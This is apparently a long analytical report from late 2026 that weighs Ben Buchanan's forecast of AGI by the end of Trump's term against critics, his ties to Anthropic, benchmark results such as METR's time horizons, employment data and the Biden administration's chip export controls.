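Read's evidence supports the conclusion that people use "AGI" in different ways. It doesn't show that the word is meaningless, in which case Buchanan's forecast could be neither true nor false. Buchanan said what he meant by it, with the phrase "almost any cognitive task". His definition is imprecise, but it clearly excludes a system that can only translate or only write software. A forecast can also be useful without a sharp threshold. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that he will be frail in ten years has told him something important, even though no particular day marks the start of frailty.

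Most of Buchanan's warnings in the interview would stand without the term "AGI", because he described systems by what they could do, and people can look for an ability such as finding security flaws without agreeing on what AGI means. Read would accept this, since he said that journalists can drop the term without denying that AI works or is powerful. He also finds it helpful to think of large language models as something like the printing press. He doubts that AI will look like the most important event of the era in fifty or a hundred years, but his complaint about the term doesn't depend on that historical judgement.

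The objection applies more strongly to the episode's title, which announces AGI but gives little other information. It also matters for the argument about jobs, because "almost any" could mean anything from three-quarters of office work to nearly all of it.

Read also worries about jobs, for a reason that doesn't depend on what AI can do. Employers, investors and politicians are attracted to the technology because they hear that it will cut labour costs, and a small number of them will decide whether to use it that way. An employer who wrongly believes that AGI is two years away might stop hiring now. The claim's possible effects are a good reason for journalists to be careful, but they have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

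### Convenience

Karpf, who writes about the history and politics of Silicon Valley, admits he doesn't know whether Klein is right. He says that Klein has sources he lacks, that those sources believe what they are saying, and that some of it surely rests on impressive results. He says he doubts them mainly because of "the sheer convenience of the proposal".

Karpf hears "a faint hint of desperation" in what Klein's sources say, as if they believe AGI must be coming soon because it has to. In March 2025 he saw a government taking itself apart, an alliance in ruins and a measles outbreak that the weakened health agencies could not handle. He saw no realistic way out short of a miracle, and AGI as its believers describe it would be one. As an example, he says that AI can't replace air traffic controllers today, but that a government that has wrecked the agency employing them would find it very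 helpful if AI could do so soon. He also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than restrict it.

Even if the believers are engaged in wishful thinking, they could still be right. The diagnosis also fits Buchanan badly. Between 2018 and 2020, before most of the events on Karpf's list, he became convinced that AI would be very important. He told Klein mainly about new dangers that AI would bring, and a person looking for rescue would probably imagine something more comforting. If the forecast was convenient for Buchanan, it was because it made his own policies look wise, which is a much more ordinary bias.

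Karpf's argument applies better to people who wanted to shrink the government. The AI Now Institute notes that Klein, in the interview, described a general sentiment that the government would inevitably have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. Someone who already wants to dismiss civil servants can use the belief that machines will soon do their work to justify it, but if the machines arrive late, the offices will be unstaffed until then.

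One part of Karpf's essay does bear on whether the forecast is true. He says investors assume that AGI will arrive, work out that it will need far more chips and electricity, and then assume that breakthroughs will supply them. He thinks this reasoning is acceptable for an investor who can spread bets across many companies, but not for making public policy. Buchanan's lines on a graph are open to the same objection, because extending them to 2028 assumes that somebody will build the power plants and chip factories. Karpf adds that research doesn't keep to a schedule, because each hard problem scientists solve reveals others.

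Buchanan would presumably answer that the recent gains had come mostly from building bigger systems, which is easier to schedule than discovery. Karpf denies this too, saying in passing that the scaling laws have not held, whereas Buchanan told ChinaTalk that they had held for five years. They may be talking about different things, since a model can keep getting better at predicting text while its users notice less and less improvement. Karpf gives no figures, so his remark doesn't settle the question, but this disagreement matters more to the forecast than anything he says about desperation.

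### Power

The AI Now Institute is less concerned with whether AGI will arrive than with who gains in the meantime. In its report, the institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that the promised benefits are so large that they outrank every other goal, yet nobody has to explain how they will come about because they are so vague. This gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands" while the AI already in use affects people's lives. The institute says both the Biden and Trump administrations went further and pushed American companies ahead through investment, executive authority and a refusal to regulate. It cites the Klein interview as evidence.

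The report also argues that talk of AGI treats people who understand the technology as experts on medicine, education and work as well. This makes the experience of others seem irrelevant, such as that of nurses who have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who have campaigned against facial recognition in schools. Workers appear in such discussions as victims of a transformation, when they could help decide how it happens. This criticism fits the interview's discussion of jobs rather well. Klein and Buchanan both worried about what would happen to office workers, but said little about what those workers might do for themselves.

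The complaint about excuses has no bearing on whether the forecast was right, because governments could misuse the prospect of AGI whether it was three years away or impossible. The institute's one historical case that does bear on the forecast is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s to seek broad advances in AI. Its backers hoped for new weapons and feared that Japan would dominate the field. They expected more computing power and data to bring results, but the programme failed even by its own standards.

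Buchanan saw officials' references to the AI research of the 1980s as complacency, but anyone who remembered the Strategic Computing Initiative had a fair reason to be wary of a White House that was excited about computing power and worried about an Asian rival. The comparison is limited, because the initiative was only one failed programme and by 2025 millions of people were using AI systems that already did some useful work.

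The Biden administration did act on present harms, which is the best reply to the charge of inaction. CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance with Ben Buchanan* lists the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination and privacy, among the administration's main achievements in AI. When Trump repealed Biden's executive order, the American Civil Liberties Union called the repeal a "grave mistake" (quoted in Reed Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, Semafor). The union thought the order had given people real protections, such as regular tests of whether agencies' AI tools complied with civil rights law. Buchanan told Klein that he had "grave concerns" about the unchecked use of AI in law enforcement (quoted in Belshaw).

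This answers only part of the complaint. The AI Bill of Rights had no legal force, and the protections that the ACLU valued applied mostly to the government's own use of AI. The institute could fairly say that the companies' products were lightly regulated, but it doesn't show that talk of AGI was the reason. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, and nobody attributes that to AGI. To make its case, the institute would need an example of a rule that officials were ready to adopt but dropped because they were waiting for AGI, and its report gives none.

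### Was Buchanan connected to an AI company?

Klein presented Buchanan as someone to whom the incentives argument did not apply. The New York Times described him as "not connected to an A.I. lab" in its episode description, but on air Klein said only that Buchanan did not work for one and that the labs were not paying him.

Albergotti published the original report of a link between Buchanan and Anthropic on 30 May 2025, nearly three months after the broadcast. He wrote that Buchanan was an adviser to the company and "has been working for Anthropic on safety and other issues". The story was mainly about Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration. Administration officials resented the company's lobbying against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and complained that it had hired former Biden staff. According to one of Albergotti's unnamed sources, Buchanan had opposed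 the administration's deal to send advanced chips to the Gulf states.

The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* repeated that Buchanan was an adviser but added nothing about how he got the role. It isn't a very careful source, since it lists an Anthropic legislative analyst as a former Biden aide, while Albergotti cites the same man as an example of staff who had worked for Republicans.

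Neither report says when Buchanan's role began. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that he did some advising for Anthropic "and other cyber and AI companies", but he gave no dates and didn't name the others. All the public evidence of the role dates from after the interview, but the wording of Albergotti's story shows that the work had started by the end of May. It could have begun a week before Albergotti's story or some time in March.

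Klein's statement on air was therefore probably true, though outsiders can't confirm it. The episode's credits name three fact-checkers, and a fact-checker would ask whether a guest has a job with an AI company. No one has published evidence that Anthropic was paying Buchanan on 4 March, or that they had begun to discuss a role. The written description is harder to defend. Even without a job or a fee, Buchanan was connected to these companies in the ordinary sense of the word, because he had dealt with them for years and his former colleagues were going to work for them. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the White House's National Economic Council, joined Anthropic in March. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked with Buchanan on the chip rules, was there by the end of May.

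Buchanan's later role advising Anthropic gives listeners some reason to discount the interview, since a former official may be careful not to offend companies he hopes to work for. But the role can't explain where the forecast came from, because he had accepted the reasoning behind it years earlier. More likely, Anthropic wanted him because he already thought this way.

His link to Anthropic is more relevant to his later writing. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Buchanan and Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House, published a New York Times op-ed on 4 May 2026 calling for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety audits of frontier models. The newspaper disclosed that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary in a conservative newsletter, objects that the op-ed's main evidence of danger was Anthropic's own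 announcement that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws. It also argues that mandatory audits would help large companies, which can absorb the cost, and crush small ones.

The newsletter is right that readers should know about the connection, and the Times evidently agreed. But calling the article a corporate memo goes too far. Software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists, so the evidence doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone. The point about costs is a serious objection to the audits, but it doesn't depend on Buchanan's connection to Anthropic.

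By then, Ball thought that prominent Americans on Twitter had largely stopped dismissing AI as hype, according to a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #162*. The loudest complaints about hype now came from the right and were about the companies' motives. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture" (getting the government to write rules that favour one's own company), The Decoder reports in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

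In March 2026 Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that his post had drawn nearly 60 million views. The remark is close to the truth for Kelly, but Buchanan went to Johns Hopkins and advised Anthropic from outside.

### Donors and Biden's AI policy

An older version of the charge concerns how Buchanan got into the White House. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about AI specialists who had come into government from outside organisations. He claimed that large AI companies were using them to influence policy and hold back competitors.

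The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) applied the argument to Buchanan, using records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that Jason Matheny, a senior White House official in 2021 and 2022, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and research organisations. Both men came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In government, Buchanan worked on limits to chip exports, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to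 keep export controls.

These links are real, but they don't show that the donors directed the policy. According to the Examiner, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the public was paying him. He had also made his argument about computing power before Anthropic's first funding round. The Examiner itself says that ties to the centre don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

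The Examiner also conflates the AI diffusion rule, a measure from the administration's last days that covered much of the world, with the earlier limits on chip exports to China. It quotes Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports, but Albergotti had used that phrase about the diffusion rule.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper also sought comment from Matheny through RAND, which he now runs, but printed none. Cruz's office did not respond.

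A more modest version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. When one foundation pays for most of a research centre, it influences which specialists the government can recruit. An administration that hired from that centre in 2021 was likely to get people who thought advanced AI would matter enormously, and less likely to get someone who shared Marcus's doubts. This could have narrowed the advice that reached the president even if nobody gave Buchanan instructions. Still, people in these circles did not all make the same forecast. Jim Mitre, who works for Matheny at RAND, declined to guess when AGI would arrive.

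## Has the forecast held up so far?

Neither forecast's deadline had passed by the end of November 2026. Klein's two to three years, counted from the broadcast, end between March 2027 and March 2028, and Buchanan's forecast runs until Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. The evidence so far can only make those dates look more or less likely.

Kevin Roose's prediction that a company would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027 has nearly come true. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back for the moment when AGI arrived might settle on "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Within days, Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported.

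### Marcus's case in March 2025

Marcus listed four things that a general intelligence would need to do reliably. It should be able to apply an abstract idea to a new case, however little the case resembles anything in its training. It should also reason soundly with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up, and understand sentences with a complicated structure and meaning. The models of early 2025 could often do these things, but he found that they could not do them reliably. He had drawn up the same list for his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and thought that nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four problems.

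Marcus used long multiplication to test whether models can generalise rather than recall examples. There are more than 10³⁸ ways to multiply a 20-digit number by a 19-digit one, so a model can have seen almost none of them in training. A system that has learned the method can apply it to all of them, as a calculator does, but one that relies on remembered examples will do worse as the numbers get longer. OpenAI's o1 did better on this test than the earlier GPT-4o, but Marcus gave it limited credit because OpenAI had probably trained it specially on mathematics.

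People make arithmetic errors too, but Marcus's answer is that AGI shouldn't. His standard is stricter than Buchanan's, which compares AI with humans. A person doing arithmetic with two 20-digit numbers would use a calculator, and a model that writes and runs a short program will also get the right answer. Buchanan could count that as doing the task, though Marcus would presumably reply that the program had done the generalising.

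His other main example was GPT-4.5. OpenAI had worked on it for more than two years under the name Orion, intending it to be GPT-5, then released it late and under a lower number. Reviews were mixed, and it cost far more to use than its competitors. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and also disappointed many people. If much larger models were only a little better, the lines on a graph that Buchanan cited pointed to less progress than he expected.

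Marcus described three scenarios. In the first, researchers solve all the remaining problems almost at once, which he compared to a miracle. In the second, they solve some of the problems in two to three years and the rest take longer. In the third, AGI is impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible.

The argument depends on how closely the four problems are linked. Suppose each had a 30 per cent chance of being solved within three years. If they were independent, the chance of solving all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent, which fits the description "almost zero". If a single advance would solve all of them, the chance would be 30 per cent. Marcus gave no such figures, but he treated the problems as separate. People who trust scaling expect general improvements in training to reduce all four kinds of error together.

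GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to the next 18 months because the companies found large gains by other means. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Marcus's doubts about simply making models bigger could therefore be correct even if AI progress doesn't slow very much. His list of missing abilities is a more durable objection, and some of the newer tests are directly relevant to it.

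### Longer tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produced the measure that most resembles Buchanan's lines on a graph. Two weeks after Klein's broadcast, it published a chart showing how the length of tasks that AI can complete had grown since 2019.

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can keep working. Models usually finish several times faster than the humans did.

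One task is to write code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. According to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*, human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it.

The table combines the estimates in "Time Horizon 1.1", which METR (2026) published in January, with later ones.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
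|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR to measure reliably |

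Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week before the interview, so the first row is close to the frontier that Buchanan and Klein were discussing. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about four hours by the spring of 2026, and Mythos Preview's horizon was at least four times that long.

METR's earlier tasks could only measure AI models on work that takes people up to sixteen hours. On 20 November 2026, METR published results from much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal was relaying a report in The Information, so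 the exact figures deserve some caution.

Assuming a 40-hour working week, a doubling every 3.6 months from September 2026 would take the horizon to nearly five working years by the end of Trump's term. A return to the old seven-month pace would take it to about four working months. These are illustrations, and neither pace is guaranteed. But a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in March 2025 would so far have underestimated the horizon.

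Professional forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by early March her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative".

#### How much the horizons can bear

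The data on how long the tasks take people are weak. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Strong models also fail so few of the hardest tasks that their limits are hard to measure, which is why the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

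The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. A blogger using the name ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. An error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This is expected, because an error that changes every task's time by the same proportion raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. He could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and the chart would understate recent progress.

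In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects more basically that the tasks are so unlike real work that the results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers. A computer can mark every answer, the tasks involve no other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased.

METR concedes much of this. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it found that models do worse on messier tasks. But "almost nothing" goes too far. The January figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 come from the same tasks, with the same flaws, so the fivefold rise between them reflects real improvement, though in well-specified technical work, which is much narrower than "almost any cognitive task".

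Success half the time is also a low standard for a worker. Mythos Preview's horizon falls to 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). With task length on a logarithmic scale, a curve of the kind METR fits has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours, the 80 per cent figure implies that b is about 0.84. The model would then fail about one in eleven tasks that take a human an hour. If its failures were random, it would get through a day of eight such tasks without a failure slightly less than half the time.

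GPT-5's failures are partly predictable. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn which tasks to give it, but would still need somebody to do the others.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its new model scored 98 per cent.

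The problems changed between those two dates because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, according to "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)". The corrections explain very little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to solve, a model that solved 5 per cent of the whole set would have solved only about 9 per cent of the solvable ones.

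ARC-AGI-3 tests Marcus's complaint about generalisation more directly, because it places an AI system in unfamiliar puzzle environments and measures how efficiently the system learns to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in "ARC-AGI-3" that the best model scored 0.5 per cent at the test's release in March 2026. Six months later Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Live Science explains that the lower score came from the foundation's neutral harness and the higher one from a special harness unavailable to rival developers.

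The neutral score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher score still matters to Buchanan's forecast, because he was talking about AI systems, and customers buy a model together with the software around it. Both scores count against the view that AI had stalled on handling new situations. But the foundation says that solving its puzzles doesn't prove AGI, since they are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result. Marcus could also object that a score of 62.7 per cent doesn't meet his standard of reliability.

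At the end of November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Mowshowitz is a commentator, and a claim this large needs confirmation from specialists, who would also have to check that the formal statement matches the real conjecture.

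If the proof stands, it counts against one of Marcus's side predictions. He allowed that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks, but he wrote "Not going to happen" about it replacing the best humans within a few years. The proof would be very hard to describe as average work, though it would not be a clean case of replacement because a human collaborator took part.

Impressive results in mathematics may still be a poor sign that AGI is near. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch, suggested that people overrate abilities that few humans have. Erdil gave the example of chess, where computers needed roughly 100,000 times more effective computing power to go from club player to world champion, even though human brains differ little in size or energy use. He inferred that evolution never optimised people for chess, which leaves machines plenty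 of room to overtake them. Abilities that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects or changing a plan when something goes wrong, were shaped by evolution and so should be harder for machines.

Erdil admitted in the same conversation that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics. His argument holds despite that mistake, because he was predicting which abilities would come late, and the 2026 tests of judgement fit that prediction rather well.

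### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The dispute over Buchanan's forecast is now largely about whether progress on tasks that can be checked quickly carries over to work that may take months to judge.

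METR's November results included some tasks of the harder kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whose warning about insiders' optimism Karpf had drawn on, said he wasn't surprised.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). They gave AI agents (models that can carry out many steps on their own) research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. Companies have also released better models since.

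Newer models still have this problem. Epoch tested six of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability, on tasks from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz says the new Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He sums this up in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* as very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

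OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks in its own researchers' daily work. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks needing four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

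These results are far below what one would expect from METR's chart. A model with a horizon of a working week should do much better than 46 per cent on a task of two to four hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is enormous and growing. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap was predictable, because an expert who already knows a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's freelancers, but that doesn't explain all of it.

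A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages helps explain why people looking at the same company can disagree about its progress. The calculation treats the two groups of tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fits a METR-style curve to them.

| Month in 2026 | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2 hours 15 minutes | About 16 minutes |

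On this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, slower than METR's trend but still fast. The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Agents became much more likely to complete hard tasks but only slightly more reliable on easy ones. Both 80 per cent figures lie outside the range of the data, and Naam reached his 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's results upwards, so the close match with his figure is partly luck. Researchers may also have given the agents trickier work as the agents improved.

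Even so, models still do remarkable things and then make errors that a competent person would not, as Marcus described. His doubt that such errors would disappear within two to three years looks well founded so far.

### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Buchanan said in late 2025 that AlphaEvolve was the best evidence yet of AI improving AI. A year later there was much stronger evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores for Anthropic's models, including three that the public has not seen, began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Luisa Rodriguez describes the study in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

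METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause, and thought that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could not have sustained the speed-up for so long. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up.

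The speed-up is therefore better established than its cause. If it spread to the whole industry and lasted, the time left in Buchanan's forecast after November 2026 would bring as much progress as more than four years at the earlier pace. But METR's finding applies to abilities that are easy to measure. Doubling the speed of progress in coding would not necessarily produce a model that can choose worthwhile experiments.

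### Jobs

Klein cared most about whether AI would replace workers, which is a separate question from what it can do in a test. By August 2026, AI had not replaced workers on a large scale. But in a paper that month, "No Widespread Displacement...", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

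That gap is large, and it appears where one would expect an effect first, since beginners tend to get the well-defined tasks that models do best. But it doesn't show that AI is doing the missing workers' jobs. Employers may have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, as Max Read feared, and the occupations most exposed to AI may have had other problems. The distinction matters for Buchanan's forecast because only actual replacement would be evidence of what AI can do.

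The absence of mass unemployment is also weak evidence against him. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so a system could be extraordinarily capable for some time before most employers worked out how to use it. In their 2025 discussion, Erdil and Barnett disagreed widely about this lag. Erdil's middle estimate was that it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5 per cent a year for a couple of years running, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years.

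AI companies offer an early view of how employers might behave. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, however, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to its research. The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year.

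### Strict and loose definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. In spring 2026 it used a very strict definition of AGI. To qualify, a system on sale to the public would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. Its cost could not exceed five times that of the human labour.

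The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition. After allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply a 50 per cent chance by about 2057 and roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so they would have put the chance by January 2029 lower still.

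This is the best evidence against an early date for AGI in the strict sense, though the panel tends to underestimate progress on tests. In the same survey, the median expert expected the 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's horizon was within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed. The experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, but it would arrive before the end of 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months.

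Buchanan's definition is easier to meet, because it asks for "almost any" cognitive task and compares AI with a human who need not be among the best in every profession. No public model met it in November 2026, since the leading ones could not do ordinary staff work to one research institute's standards. Whether one will by January 2029 depends on judgement and reliability, which have improved much more slowly than coding and mathematics. The chance looks higher than it did in March 2025, but "quite likely" would be hard to defend from the tests alone. Klein's dates leave ten months less to solve the same problems, and his wording requires a system that beats humans. Marcus is still more likely to be right than Klein, although his "almost zero" now seems too confident.

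On the loosest reading, Buchanan's forecast has already come true, because a model that solves a set of research-level mathematics problems and completes a week of expert programming half the time can fairly be called extraordinarily capable. Transformative AI is an intermediate standard, because it requires large effects in the world as well as ability. The same experts who forecast AGI for 2050 gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

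## What had the Biden White House done to prepare?

Buchanan described the administration's work to Klein as a foundation for the next team. Most of it was guidance, agreements and instructions to agencies. Only the chip export controls and a reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order were binding on companies before he left office in January 2025.

| Date | Measure | Binding? | Main content |
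|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, tightened in October 2023 and December 2024 | Chip export controls | Yes, on exporters | Licences for selling advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China |
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments | No | Seven AI companies promised to test models before release and protect their weights |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | On agencies, and on companies that had to report | Reports to the government on the most powerful models and largest computing clusters |
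| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | No power over companies | Testing by agreement, and guidance for developers |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks with China | No | One meeting on the risks of AI |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum | On agencies only | Orders to test frontier models, use them and protect them from spies |
| January 2025 | Rule on worldwide chip sales | Yes, but companies had until May to comply | Licences for chip sales to most of the world, and for exporting the weights of the most powerful models |
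| January 2025 | Order on AI infrastructure | On agencies only | Federal land for large data centres |

### Chips

The October 2022 rules came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Anyone who wanted to sell China an AI chip above a set performance level needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, which was essential because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China that stayed just inside the limits. BIS rewrote the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

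These controls would have been sensible without any expectation of AGI, for the military reasons Buchanan gave ChinaTalk. The forecast strengthens the case, because holding China's AI companies back by two years is worth much more if AI becomes decisive in those years.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, BIS published a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it extended the controls on chips, added controls on model weights and set security standards for storing advanced chips. The weight controls covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while most other countries, including India and Poland, faced limits on how much computing power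 they could import. Exports of advanced chips to China remained blocked.

This is the Biden measure whose rationale depends most on very capable AI being near. Part of it would make sense anyway, because smugglers were moving chips to China through other countries. But limiting how many chips Poland may own reduces American companies' sales and annoys a friendly government, which is hard to justify unless the location of the largest AI systems is about to matter a great deal. The rule had no practical effect on companies while Biden was president, because BIS's *Advanced compute resources* gave them 120 days to comply, and a year for a few provisions.

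### Promises, tests and talks

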